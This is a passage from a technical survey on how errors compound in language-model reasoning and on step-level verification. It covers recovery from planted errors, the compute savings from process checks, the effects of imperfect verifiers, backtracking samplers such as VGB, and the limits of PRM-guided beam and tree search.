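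Written reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. When asked for the sum of many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six without it. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 words and GPT-5 reached 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) narrows these findings. It used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that a counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed. At each step, the model only had to read back the counter, add 1 and write down the result, whereas the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition. How fast accuracy decays therefore depends on the work in each step as well as the number of steps.

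In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that past mistakes affected models more than the results with thinking models would suggest. They placed wrong answers to a question earlier in the conversation, as if the model had given them, and then asked the question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on spatial mathematics and 40% worse on coding. In smaller open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Unlike in the running sum, the model here can simply copy the earlier answer, so the setting is closer to a long solution in which the model returns to a quantity it has already computed wrongly.

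Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for interactive 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's scores on one task at 13 stages were roughly a fifth of its scores on short sequences. Its scores fell much less when it worked through a coding tool. The decline does not show that the error rate rises, since a constant rate would also produce lower scores on longer tasks.

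### Recovery from a wrong first step

Self-conditioning concerns whether one error makes the next more likely. Whether a model can repair an error is a separate question. Reasoning models are the natural place to look for repair, since their long traces are full of remarks such as "wait" and "alternatively". Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that researchers have overestimated these models' ability to correct their errors.

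In one study, two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters generated 64 traces for each of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The researchers defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively". They cut the trace there, made the model answer at once, and counted the step as wrong if that answer was wrong. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's final answers was on average 40% lower after a wrong first step than after a right one.

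This comparison does not isolate the effect of an error. A sound first step can still count as wrong because the model needs more work before it can answer. Hard problems also make both early and late failures more likely. Liao and colleagues partly address this confound by sorting problems into three bands of difficulty. The drop was 43% in the hardest band and 33% in the easiest, so difficulty does not explain all of it, but problems within a band still differ in difficulty.

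In their other experiment, they changed the step directly. They took the closing summary of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its first step. In a second version, they also replaced the correct answer, wherever it still appeared, with a number off by 1 or 10. Both versions then continued with the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Final accuracy after the correct summary | Final accuracy after the altered summary |
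|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

These drops are large for such a small change, but the altered text is an unusual first step. It is a finished solution that nearly states a wrong answer, so a model that relies on it has little left to work out. The correct version nearly states the right answer, which raises the baseline. The gap therefore combines the harm of a misleading summary with the help of an accurate one, and neither effect is typical of an error in the second line of a solution.

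Liao and colleagues also built a test that avoids the inflated baseline, and it showed much less harm from flawed first steps. The test, LaBoR, pairs 53 competition problems with flawed first steps written by the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept a flawed step only if that model and a larger one both failed to recover from it. They then compared eight models' accuracy when given the flawed step and when given the question alone. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. Accuracy had limited room to fall, since Qwen3-235B solved only 47.2% of the problems, but the losses would have been larger if early errors usually led to wrong answers.

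### Pruning weak starts

Even a correlation between early steps and final answers helps in deciding which attempts to continue. Liao and colleagues had each model write the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, scored these openings with the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, and had the model finish only the 16 with the highest scores. The final answer was the majority vote among those 16. Across four models, average accuracy was within 0.1 points of the accuracy of a majority vote among all 64 or up to 1.1 points higher, with 28% to 29% as many tokens.

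Most of that saving comes from finishing fewer solutions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 64 full solutions to a 2024 AIME problem took about 616,000 tokens, or 9,600 each. Sixteen full solutions take about 154,000, and the 48 abandoned openings add 25,000, for a total of 179,000. Sixteen solutions picked at random would have used even fewer tokens, so the step check contributes only the accuracy that its selected 16 gain over a random 16.

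A 72-billion-parameter ORM did about as well on these openings as the PRM. Openings of only 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. This experiment therefore supports checking a partial solution early, but not training the checker on step labels.

### Recovery from planted errors

Planting an error in a solution controls for the difficulty of the question, because researchers can compare the same question with and without the error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as a shifted decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication, and the original model continued as though it had written the altered text. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan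 and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to 100 grade-school problems. Each partial solution contained one false equation, such as 42 + 14 = 54, and they compared the results with those from the same partial solutions left intact.

| Model | Study | GSM8K accuracy without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | Silver and colleagues | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Silver and colleagues | 96.4% | 43.1% |
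| QwQ Preview (32B, reasoning) | Silver and colleagues | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B, reasoning) | Silver and colleagues | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Ministral (3B) | Aravindan and Kejriwal | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Aravindan and Kejriwal | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | Aravindan and Kejriwal | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Aravindan and Kejriwal | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Aravindan and Kejriwal | 97% | 98% |

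The premise that models never repair errors is nearly true of the small models but false of the strongest ones, at least for this kind of error. DeepSeek-R1 also recovered almost completely on harder competition problems, where its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.0%. Aravindan and Kejriwal give an example in which Gemini 3 Flash is given the line 40 − 7 = 89, calls it a typo and continues with 33. GPT-4o-mini, given 42 + 14 = 54, halves the 54 without correcting it.

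Recovery also depends on whose text the model is continuing. QwQ reached 66.4% when continuing its own altered reasoning, but only 24.0% when continuing another model's altered reasoning. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to start its usual self-questioning when the preceding text was in an unfamiliar style.

Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how well models recover in practice. Silver and colleagues warn that their planted errors may be easy to spot, since the model would have been unlikely to write them itself. A model's natural mistakes were likely enough for it to generate, so it may well miss them on rereading. Also, neither study planted a bad choice of method, which is harder to fix than a low-level slip.

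### How long a failed attempt can still succeed

A more natural measurement starts from an attempt that really failed and uses rollouts to estimate the value of its prefixes.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, did this for 131 competition problems that their models solved only some of the time. They kept the first 10% to 90% of one failed attempt at each problem and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They did the same with successful attempts. The table shows the results when they kept 30%. The base model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the other models are versions of it with further RLVR training.

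| Model | From the question alone | After 30% of a failed attempt | After 30% of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on problems it nearly always solved | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Trained on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on prefixes of its failed attempts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The problems are the same in every column, so difficulty cannot explain the gap between failed and successful openings. The opening matters, but when the base model continued from nearly a third of the way through a failed attempt, it still succeeded about three quarters as often as when it started from scratch. Many failures therefore depend on something that happens later, and a check in the first third would find no fatal error in them. Accuracy fell further as the model continued from later points in the failed attempt.

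Averages over many attempts can hide sudden changes in single ones. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems by Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on. They cut each attempt at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the attempts they show, the continuations' success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. That pattern suggests a turning point, and one check before it would be more useful than several after it.

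One method trains a small network to find good places to cut a model's reasoning, using only the correctness of the final answers that followed. It discards everything after the cut and has the model continue after a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Averaged over four models and six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 37.1% with 32 ordinary attempts to 55.3% with 16 attempts plus up to 16 corrections. The learned cuts did better than both random cuts and starting over. Inserting the same words into the model's own reasoning had little effect, perhaps because the model treated them as part of its existing line of thought.

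Part of this gain may come from saving tokens rather than correcting errors. Each attempt had a token limit, and one of the four models often ran out of room before it could answer. Asking that model to be concise helps even if every step so far was sound. The limit may also contribute to the low success rates after late cuts, which leave fewer tokens for recovery. When Jeon and colleagues doubled the limit, their method's lead over the best rival correction method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

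Models can also learn to recover from early errors. Kim and colleagues found that training on ordinary problems did not improve recovery, while training that started from failed prefixes reduced the loss at the 30% cut from 12.0 points to 6.5 but left the model making less use of good openings. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, report a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model continuing from a flawed first step. It solved 20% of the problems before training, 19% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 24% after training on flawed openings. With 100 problems, the standard error is about four points, so these differences could be chance. Nam and colleagues found a larger effect when they added synthetic mistakes to the conversations in RLVR training, which improved performance after earlier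 errors by 43% to 60% over ordinary RLVR. All three groups rewarded only the final answer, so outcome supervision can reduce the compounding that step checks are supposed to prevent, provided that training includes enough flawed openings.

### Errors that cluster on a few steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured the error rate at each step of two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, which takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces swap sides on a one-row board, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 168 for $n = 12$. The prompt explained the best strategy. In one condition, a separate model call made each move, given only the current position. This protects the model from its past mistakes but also prevents it from detecting them.

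On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero for most moves but over 50% for a few. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on a longer version of that puzzle. The difficult moves mostly differed between models, so they reflect each model's weaknesses more than the puzzle itself.

A made-up example shows why this matters for checking. Suppose a puzzle takes 168 moves, and the model has a 99.9% success rate on 166 of them and a 40% success rate on the other two. It would then solve the whole puzzle about 14% of the time, whereas using the average accuracy per move, 99.2%, in $p^n$ would predict 25%. Fixing the two difficult moves would raise the success rate to about 85%, while fixing any other two would make almost no difference.

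Because errors cluster, we also can't assume that another try is as good as the first. A common remedy is to sample each move several times and take a majority vote. This works if mistakes are scattered, but if the model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time, more votes make the wrong result more likely. At $n = 12$, o4-mini with voting solved Checkers Jumping in 16% of runs. An accurate step check avoids this problem because it can reject the wrong move until the right one appears, which takes 2.5 tries on average at a 40% success rate. A checker built from the same model might miss the same errors, though, and the differences between models are a reason to use another model for checking.

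The remedy that Pushkin and Abbé propose needs no separate checker. Whenever samples for a move disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system combines these predictions by voting. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs at $n = 12$ and 76% at $n = 13$. The method works partly because a move's difficulty depends on how the model arrives at it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the $n = 15$ puzzle right only half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Errors clearly depend on what comes before, and here correct earlier moves made the next one more reliable, which is the reverse of self-conditioning on mistakes.

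Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar argument about tokens. They divide the $n$ tokens of a text into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and the rest, which nearby text almost determines:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on non-key tokens, is close to zero, reliability depends on the number of key tokens rather than the length of the output. On this account, success declines slowly with length, or levels off once the model has made the key decisions.

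That conclusion depends on how $k$ grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share stays constant, $k$ is proportional to $n$ and success still decays exponentially, only at a lower rate. A slower-than-exponential decline requires $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$, which they hypothesize. They describe their model as a synthesis of other findings, and nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark. The step-by-step measurements from Checkers Jumping are better evidence for clustering, though they come from a single puzzle.

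### Where an early check helps

The benefit of catching a particular error follows from the progress of the bad step. Suppose a checker detects a bad step $t$ with probability $d$ and sends the model back to the prefix before it, and leave aside false alarms and the cost of retrying. The success rate then rises by

$$d \,\big[\, Q^{\pi}(x, z_{1:t-1}) - Q^{\pi}(x, z_{1:t}) \,\big] = -d\,\Delta_t^{\pi}.$$

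In the bakery problem, the value fell from 0.875 to 0.125 at line 2, so a checker that always notices the slip adds 0.75. If the model nearly always corrected the slip itself, the value would hardly fall and the checker would add almost nothing. The same pattern holds for the errors that Silver and colleagues planted in grade-school problems, where perfect detection would have added about 78 points for Mistral Nemo and about 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

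A long chain alone therefore does not justify step checks, because $p^n$ gives the chance that an output contains no errors, and a reasoning model's trace can contain many errors and still end in the right answer. Checks matter most for errors that the model will not correct by itself. Some errors change something outside the text, and more text cannot undo them, so the check has to come before the action. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates a false statement in an agent's record from the underlying error in its environment, and warns in its title against removing only the statement.

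The other factor in the formula is $d$. A step check is almost ideally suited to the mistakes in Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Voting over more samples doesn't remove these mistakes, because the models repeat them, but a program that counts the pieces on the board would catch every one immediately.

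A poor choice of approach is often hard to detect when it is made. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on forks in long tasks, where they had to pick the option that would turn out better. Errors were concentrated on forks whose consequences appeared much later. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest hardly helped, changing accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models reasoned longest on the forks they most often got wrong, which suggests that they detected the difficulty but that the deciding evidence did not yet exist. A checker that sees only the work up to the fork would lack the same evidence, so these errors may not be detectable until a later checkpoint or a test of the finished work.

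## How much sampling a step check saves, and what an unreliable one costs

A step check saves computation by letting the model retry a bad step instead of a whole solution. How much it saves depends on how often the model errs and how long the output is.

### The saving from a perfect check

Suppose a solution has $H$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the solution is acceptable only if every step is right. With an outcome check, the model writes whole solutions until one passes. That takes $1/p^H$ attempts on average, each $H$ steps long. With a perfect step check, the model rewrites each step until it passes, which takes $1/p$ tries per step. The expected numbers of generated steps are

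$$C_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{H}{p^H}, \qquad C_{\text{step}} = \frac{H}{p}.$$

The table also includes an intermediate scheme, in which the checker detects the first bad step but the model restarts from the beginning. The expected number of sampled steps is $(p^{-H} - 1)/(1 - p)$.

| $p$ | $H$ | Errors per attempt | Check finished outputs | Stop at the first error and restart | Retry each bad step |
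|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10,240 | 2,046 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 17 | 13 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 273 | 173 | 101 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 16,900 | 3,360 | 105 |

The step check reduces the sampling needed by a factor of $1/p^{H-1}$, which grows roughly exponentially with the number of errors in a typical attempt. With half an error per attempt, it saves about a third of the sampling. With five errors, it reduces sampling by a factor of 160 or more. Most of that reduction comes from resuming at the last good step instead of starting over. In the last row, stopping early cuts sampling by a factor of five, and resuming cuts it by a further factor of 32.

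These figures leave out the compute used for checking. In the second row, the step check runs about 10.5 times and the outcome check 1.7 times. If every check takes as much compute as writing a step, step checking uses more in total, 21 units compared with about 18 for outcome checking. Verifiers that use little compute therefore matter most for short outputs. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes one with about 2 million parameters that reads the generating model's internal states at the end of each step instead of rereading the text. The paper uses it to rank finished solutions, but the model has already computed those states by the end of each step.

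The formulas also assume that every step is equally difficult. In the made-up puzzle of 168 moves, two of them difficult, checking only finished attempts requires sampling about 1,240 moves per success, and checking every move requires about 171. Checking only the two difficult moves and the finished attempt requires about 202. A developer who knows where the errors cluster can therefore get nearly all the saving without checking every step.

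### Tasks that are hard without a step check

In Botta and colleagues' simplest example, a model writes $D$ random bits, one per call, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Sampling whole strings until one is acceptable takes $2^D D$ calls on average, while checking each bit and resampling it if it is wrong takes $2D$. For $D = 10$, the averages are 10,240 and 20 calls, as shown in the table's first row.

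They also construct a task on which every possible algorithm does badly if it has no process verifier. A string is acceptable if it has an even number of ones. The model picks the first $D-1$ bits at random, then adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the first $D-1$ bits match a secret string. An algorithm must output something that is acceptable and that the model could have written, so it has to find the secret, and a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it was wrong. The theorem gives a lower bound of $2^{D-1}$ expected calls. (Guessing in random order takes about half as many on average, which is still exponential.)

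A completability check would not help with this task because any unfinished string can be extended to one with an even number of ones, so the check would accept every prefix. A verifier would have to estimate value instead, which drops to zero once the prefix differs from the secret. Some savings depend on knowing what a particular model will write next.

The other hardness result involves no secret. It uses the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Suppose the list is 9, 8, 5 and 3, the total is 16, and a model decides at random whether to take each number in turn. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding it up. Taking the 9 makes success impossible because the remaining numbers cannot make 7, though this isn't obvious when the 9 is chosen. A completability check would reject the 9 immediately, and the model would finish after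 about two tries per number.

For long lists, however, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A fast completability check would be such a method, since it would lead the model straight to a solution. The main objection to the theorems is therefore that they count calls to the model but not the verifier's computation, so they may miss work that has moved from the generator to the verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing the true value of a prefix is typically intractable as well.

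The objection is weaker when partial work is easy to judge. A program can tell whether a bracket string can still be completed if it tracks which brackets are open and how much room is left. In the bakery problem, checking a multiplication takes less work than solving the problem, and a solution that reaches an answer through sound steps is correct. The objection is strongest for choices of approach, where judging the choice may require carrying it out.

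Even a perfect completability check changes how often the model produces each acceptable output. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with strings of random bits that must contain at least one zero. Seven three-bit strings qualify, and the model is equally likely to produce each of them without the check. The check accepts every prefix until the model has written 11, then rejects a one, so the last bit must be zero. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time, and each of the other six appears an eighth of the time.

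This bias matters to someone who wants varied outputs, or constrained text that reads as naturally as the model's usual text, but not to someone who needs one valid proof. Exact values would remove it. They are 1 for the prefix 0 and ¾ for the prefix 1, because one of the four strings that begin with 1 is unacceptable. If the program weights each bit by its value, the first bit is 0 with probability 4/7, and all seven acceptable strings are equally likely.

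### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose now that the verifier misses a share $m$ of bad steps and rejects a share $f$ of good ones, independently at every step. The chance that an accepted step is right is

$$r = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)m}.$$

In the last row of the table, $p = 0.95$ and $H = 100$. If the verifier misses 20% of bad steps and rejects 2% of good ones, then $r = 0.931/0.941 \approx 0.989$, and a whole solution is right with probability $r^{100} \approx 34\%$, compared with 0.6% without any checks. If an outcome check then examines each finished solution, finding a right one takes about three tries on average. Each try takes about 106 generated steps, so the total is roughly 310, compared with 105 for a perfect step check and 16,900 for the outcome check alone.

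A mediocre step check and a reliable outcome check do much better together than either does alone. Missed errors do more damage than false alarms. Cutting the miss rate from 20% to 10% raises the success rate from 34% to 59%, while raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 20% lowers it only to 27%. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes between a verifier accepting a faulty prefix, which can cause a wrong answer, and rejecting a correct one, which can cause a needless "I don't know".

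The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. *Guided Verifier* (2026) uses a simpler version, $(1 - \varepsilon\delta)^T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, $\delta$ is the share of errors missed and $T$ is the number of steps. This formula gives 37% for the same case. *Guided Verifier* acknowledges that the verifier may miss more errors on hard samples, but argues that this only makes $\delta$ larger.

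An average miss rate can hide the problem, though. Suppose the verifier catches every error in four fifths of problems and none in the remaining fifth, which involve a kind of mistake it never detects. Its average miss rate is still 20%. Ignoring false alarms, the first attempt now succeeds 80% of the time, which is more often than if its misses were independent. But each attempt at the remaining problems still has only a 0.6% chance of success, so the average number of attempts per solved problem is about 35 instead of three.

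Systematic false alarms can be just as harmful. A verifier that rejects 2% of good steps at random does little harm, because the model can replace a rejected step with an equally good one. But if the verifier always rejects a valid but unfamiliar method, the model must keep trying until it writes something the verifier accepts, and if no other method works, every accepted continuation is wrong.

### How small errors in value accumulate

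Rohatgi and colleagues study a different kind of mistake, in which the verifier estimates the value of each prefix slightly wrongly. Their aim is to sample acceptable outputs in the same proportions as the model would produce them. If $\pi$ is the model and $\pi^*$ is this target distribution, two quantities determine the cost:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{act}} = \max_{h,\, y_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

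Sequence-level coverage, $C_{\text{seq}}$, is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the model's for any whole output. Action-level coverage, $C_{\text{act}}$, is the largest such ratio for any single step. Sampling whole outputs takes time proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$, while sampling step by step with exact values takes time proportional to $C_{\text{act}} H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and the output must not contain c. The target raises the probability of an a from 1/3 to 1/2, so $C_{\text{act}} = 1.5$ and $C_{\text{seq}} = 1.5^H$. For 100 letters, $C_{\text{seq}}$ is about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

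Step-by-step sampling becomes inaccurate when the verifier's estimates are slightly off. Suppose the verifier in this example overestimates by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is an a, and is otherwise exact. No estimate is wrong by more than that factor, however long the string, but the program uses a new estimate to choose each letter, so it is too likely to choose a every time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it writes an a 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,240 of them on average, almost five standard deviations above the correct average of 5,000. The outputs are still correct, since none contains a c, but they no longer follow the intended distribution.

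A delay in the verifier's scores does more damage. In another of their examples, the reward is the share of ones in a string of random bits, and the target gives each bit a 73% chance of being a one. The verifier returns the true values one step late, so its score for a prefix ignores the newest bit. Both candidates for the next bit then get the same score, and the program picks between them at random, which gives each bit a 50% chance of being a one. A poor choice affects the score only after the program has committed to it.

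### Going back

Erasing recent text lets a program use information that becomes available only after that text was sampled. Botta and colleagues tested a simple rule. When a trained verifier rejects the current prefix, the program erases the last few tokens, refills those positions with the model's most likely tokens, and continues sampling. The program is allowed to do this only a few times per output.

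They trained a small language model on balanced bracket strings and prompted it with unusual prefixes on which it had made mistakes. The verifier was a single linear layer trained on a few hundred examples. Without it, the model completed 33% of these prefixes correctly. With the verifier and up to four erasures of six tokens each, it completed 92%. The length of the erasure mattered even without a verifier. When the researchers forced a single erasure, the model completed 37% correctly after going back one token and 79% after going back eight. On 10,000 new prompts that were unusual in the same way, the verifier and up to four erasures of four tokens cut errors from 462 to 200. They also report gains on writing Python test cases.

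This rule needs settings for how far and how often to go back. Rohatgi and colleagues replace them with a random walk called VGB. The walk moves over the tree of all possible prefixes, starting from the empty one, and makes each move as follows:

1. With probability ½, stay at the current prefix. This pause serves a technical purpose in the proof.
2. Otherwise, assign a weight to going back one step, equal to the estimated value of the current prefix, $\hat V(y_{1:h})$.
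3. Assign a weight to each possible next step, equal to the model's probability for it times the estimated value of the longer prefix, $\pi(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$.
4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. From a finished output, the only move is back.

After a fixed number of moves the program returns the current prefix if it is a finished output, and otherwise runs the walk again.

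If the values are exact, the weights of all the next steps add up to the value of the current prefix, so the walk is equally likely to go back or forward. If the continuations look worse than the current prefix did, the walk is more likely to go back than forward. In the example with delayed scores, ignoring pauses, the walk goes back 65% of the time after a zero and 41% of the time after a one. It therefore removes zeros more often than ones, even though the verifier was no help when the program first wrote them.

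The walk tolerates errors because each estimate has two opposite effects. An inflated value for a prefix makes the walk both enter that prefix and backtrack from it more often. These effects cancel in the long run, and the time the walk spends at a finished output is proportional to the model's probability for that output times its final score. If an exact outcome check supplies the final score, the finished outputs appear in the right proportions even when the prefix estimates are wrong.

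Their main theorem assumes such an outcome check and estimated values that are all within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon_V$ of the truth. Then a walk of about $H^2 (1+\varepsilon_V)^4$ moves, up to logarithmic factors, ends at a finished output with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon_V)H)$, and the distribution of those outputs is as close to the target as desired. Including reruns, the total number of moves grows as $H^3$, or as $H^2$ with a modification. A second theorem requires only average accuracy and no outcome check, but it allows about $H^5$ moves and guarantees only that the walk produces most of the outputs that the target favours, possibly much less often than the target would.

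Polynomial growth in the number of sampled steps is far better than exponential growth for long outputs, but not necessarily for moderate ones. For 100 steps, $H^2$ is 10,000 before constants and logarithms, the same order of magnitude as the 16,900 steps that an outcome check alone requires at $p = 0.95$.

The experiments mostly measure how well VGB preserves the target distribution. When avoiding the letter c, VGB with trained values came closer to the target than step-by-step sampling, and the gap widened as outputs got longer. On a task where the value is hard to learn at most positions and obvious at others, VGB also found acceptable outputs in less time. On bracket strings, Rohatgi and colleagues gave VGB and two block-by-block methods about the same number of model calls, and no setting of either block-by-block method beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. For Python test cases,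 VGB matched the target's mix of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, and the cases were about equally varied.

They also had a model write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The usual method blocks forbidden tokens one at a time, which can leave a sentence with no natural way to continue. VGB used a fixed guess at how often the model would break the rule and needed no trained verifier. A language model rated its sentences as more coherent. The researchers acknowledge that these benefits mostly required extra computation.

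*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies the method to generators that produce continuous data by removing noise in stages. On a two-dimensional test problem with a badly distorted verifier, the distance from the target was 2.78 after the process had returned to a finished sample 512 times, and 1.07 after 32,768 returns. An exact verifier reached 1.00. The verifier's errors did not change where the process ended up, but overcoming them took 64 times as many returns.

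### What search does to a trained PRM

Most systems that use PRMs during generation search for the highest score instead of sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search, which keeps only the best few prefixes at each step, can fail even if the scores are exact values. Suppose outputs starting with 1 always earn a reward of 1/512, while those starting with 0 earn a full reward of 1 with probability 1/1,024 and nothing otherwise. Starting with 1 has twice the value, so a narrow beam soon contains only prefixes that start with 1 and never finds the full reward. Sampling outputs in proportion to their probability times their reward finds it a third of the time.

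Trained PRMs also make errors, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of the consequences. The experiments used a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems, with a PRM trained on rollout labels. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with a small budget, but its lead disappeared as the budget grew to 256 solutions, and it often fell behind.

They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest no method made much progress. This fits the compute formulas. On easy problems most attempts succeed anyway, so rejecting bad steps saves little computation, while the PRM's errors still do harm. Choosing the method by difficulty and budget nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter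 of the computation, such as 16 solutions instead of 64, although this figure leaves out the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

Some of the solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The search had found text that the PRM overrated. Lookahead search generally did worst for a given amount of compute, even though it writes a few more steps before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues attribute the weak results to exploitation of the PRM, though lookahead also uses part of its compute on the extra steps.

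In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain how ranking turns random errors into bias. They treat each score as the true value plus a bounded bias and random noise. Picking the highest of many scores favours candidates whose noise happens to raise their scores, and if most candidates are dead ends, the one whose score is raised most is probably a dead end too.

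Suppose a PRM's scores have independent noise, and one sound prefix has a true score two standard deviations of that noise above every dead end's. The chance that a dead end scores highest is 8% with one dead end, 29% with seven, and 62% with 63. Widening the search hurts here because it adds only dead ends. If one candidate in eight were sound, going from eight candidates to 64 would lower that chance from 29% to about 7%. Independent noise alone therefore can't explain why wider searches do worse. Sound candidates must also be rare, or the PRM must make the same mistake about many similar candidates.

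The risk then compounds over the length of the solution. If each round of selection has a 5% chance of dropping every sound prefix, only 36% of searches still have one after 20 rounds. This part of the theory assumes that a search can't recover after losing every sound prefix, which is reasonable for short solutions without revisions but too pessimistic for reasoning models that correct themselves.

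### Search and best-of-N at equal cost

A fair comparison must count all the text the model generates, including abandoned branches. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, made such a comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the PRM Zhang and colleagues released.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
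|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 solutions, scored at the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| One path, best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search with 4 paths | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Beam search generated about two and a half times as much text as best-of-8 and was no more accurate. Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly completes solutions from promising prefixes and uses their final scores to decide where to search next, generated eleven times as much text as best-of-8. The search that generated the least text followed one path and chose among six candidates at each step. It used a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was only about one percentage point less accurate.

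At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so there was room to do better. The correlation between the PRM's scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Search has to use the weaker early scores, while best-of-N can rely on the late ones. The averages also include many easy sets, where search helps little. On AIME 2024, beam search solved nine of the 30 problems and best-of-8 solved five. Snell and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it comes from only four problems.

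Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search lost its advantage over plain sampling as the number of solutions grew. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search led plain sampling by over 20 points when each produced one solution, but trailed by about 5 points when each produced 32. On MATH it ended nearly 30 points behind. Beam search had the larger budget, since it generated eight candidates for each path at every step.

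To find the cause, Yu and colleagues ran rollouts from the prefixes considered in searches guided by a verifier trained only on final answers. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the verifier had discarded every prefix from which the model could still reach the right answer.

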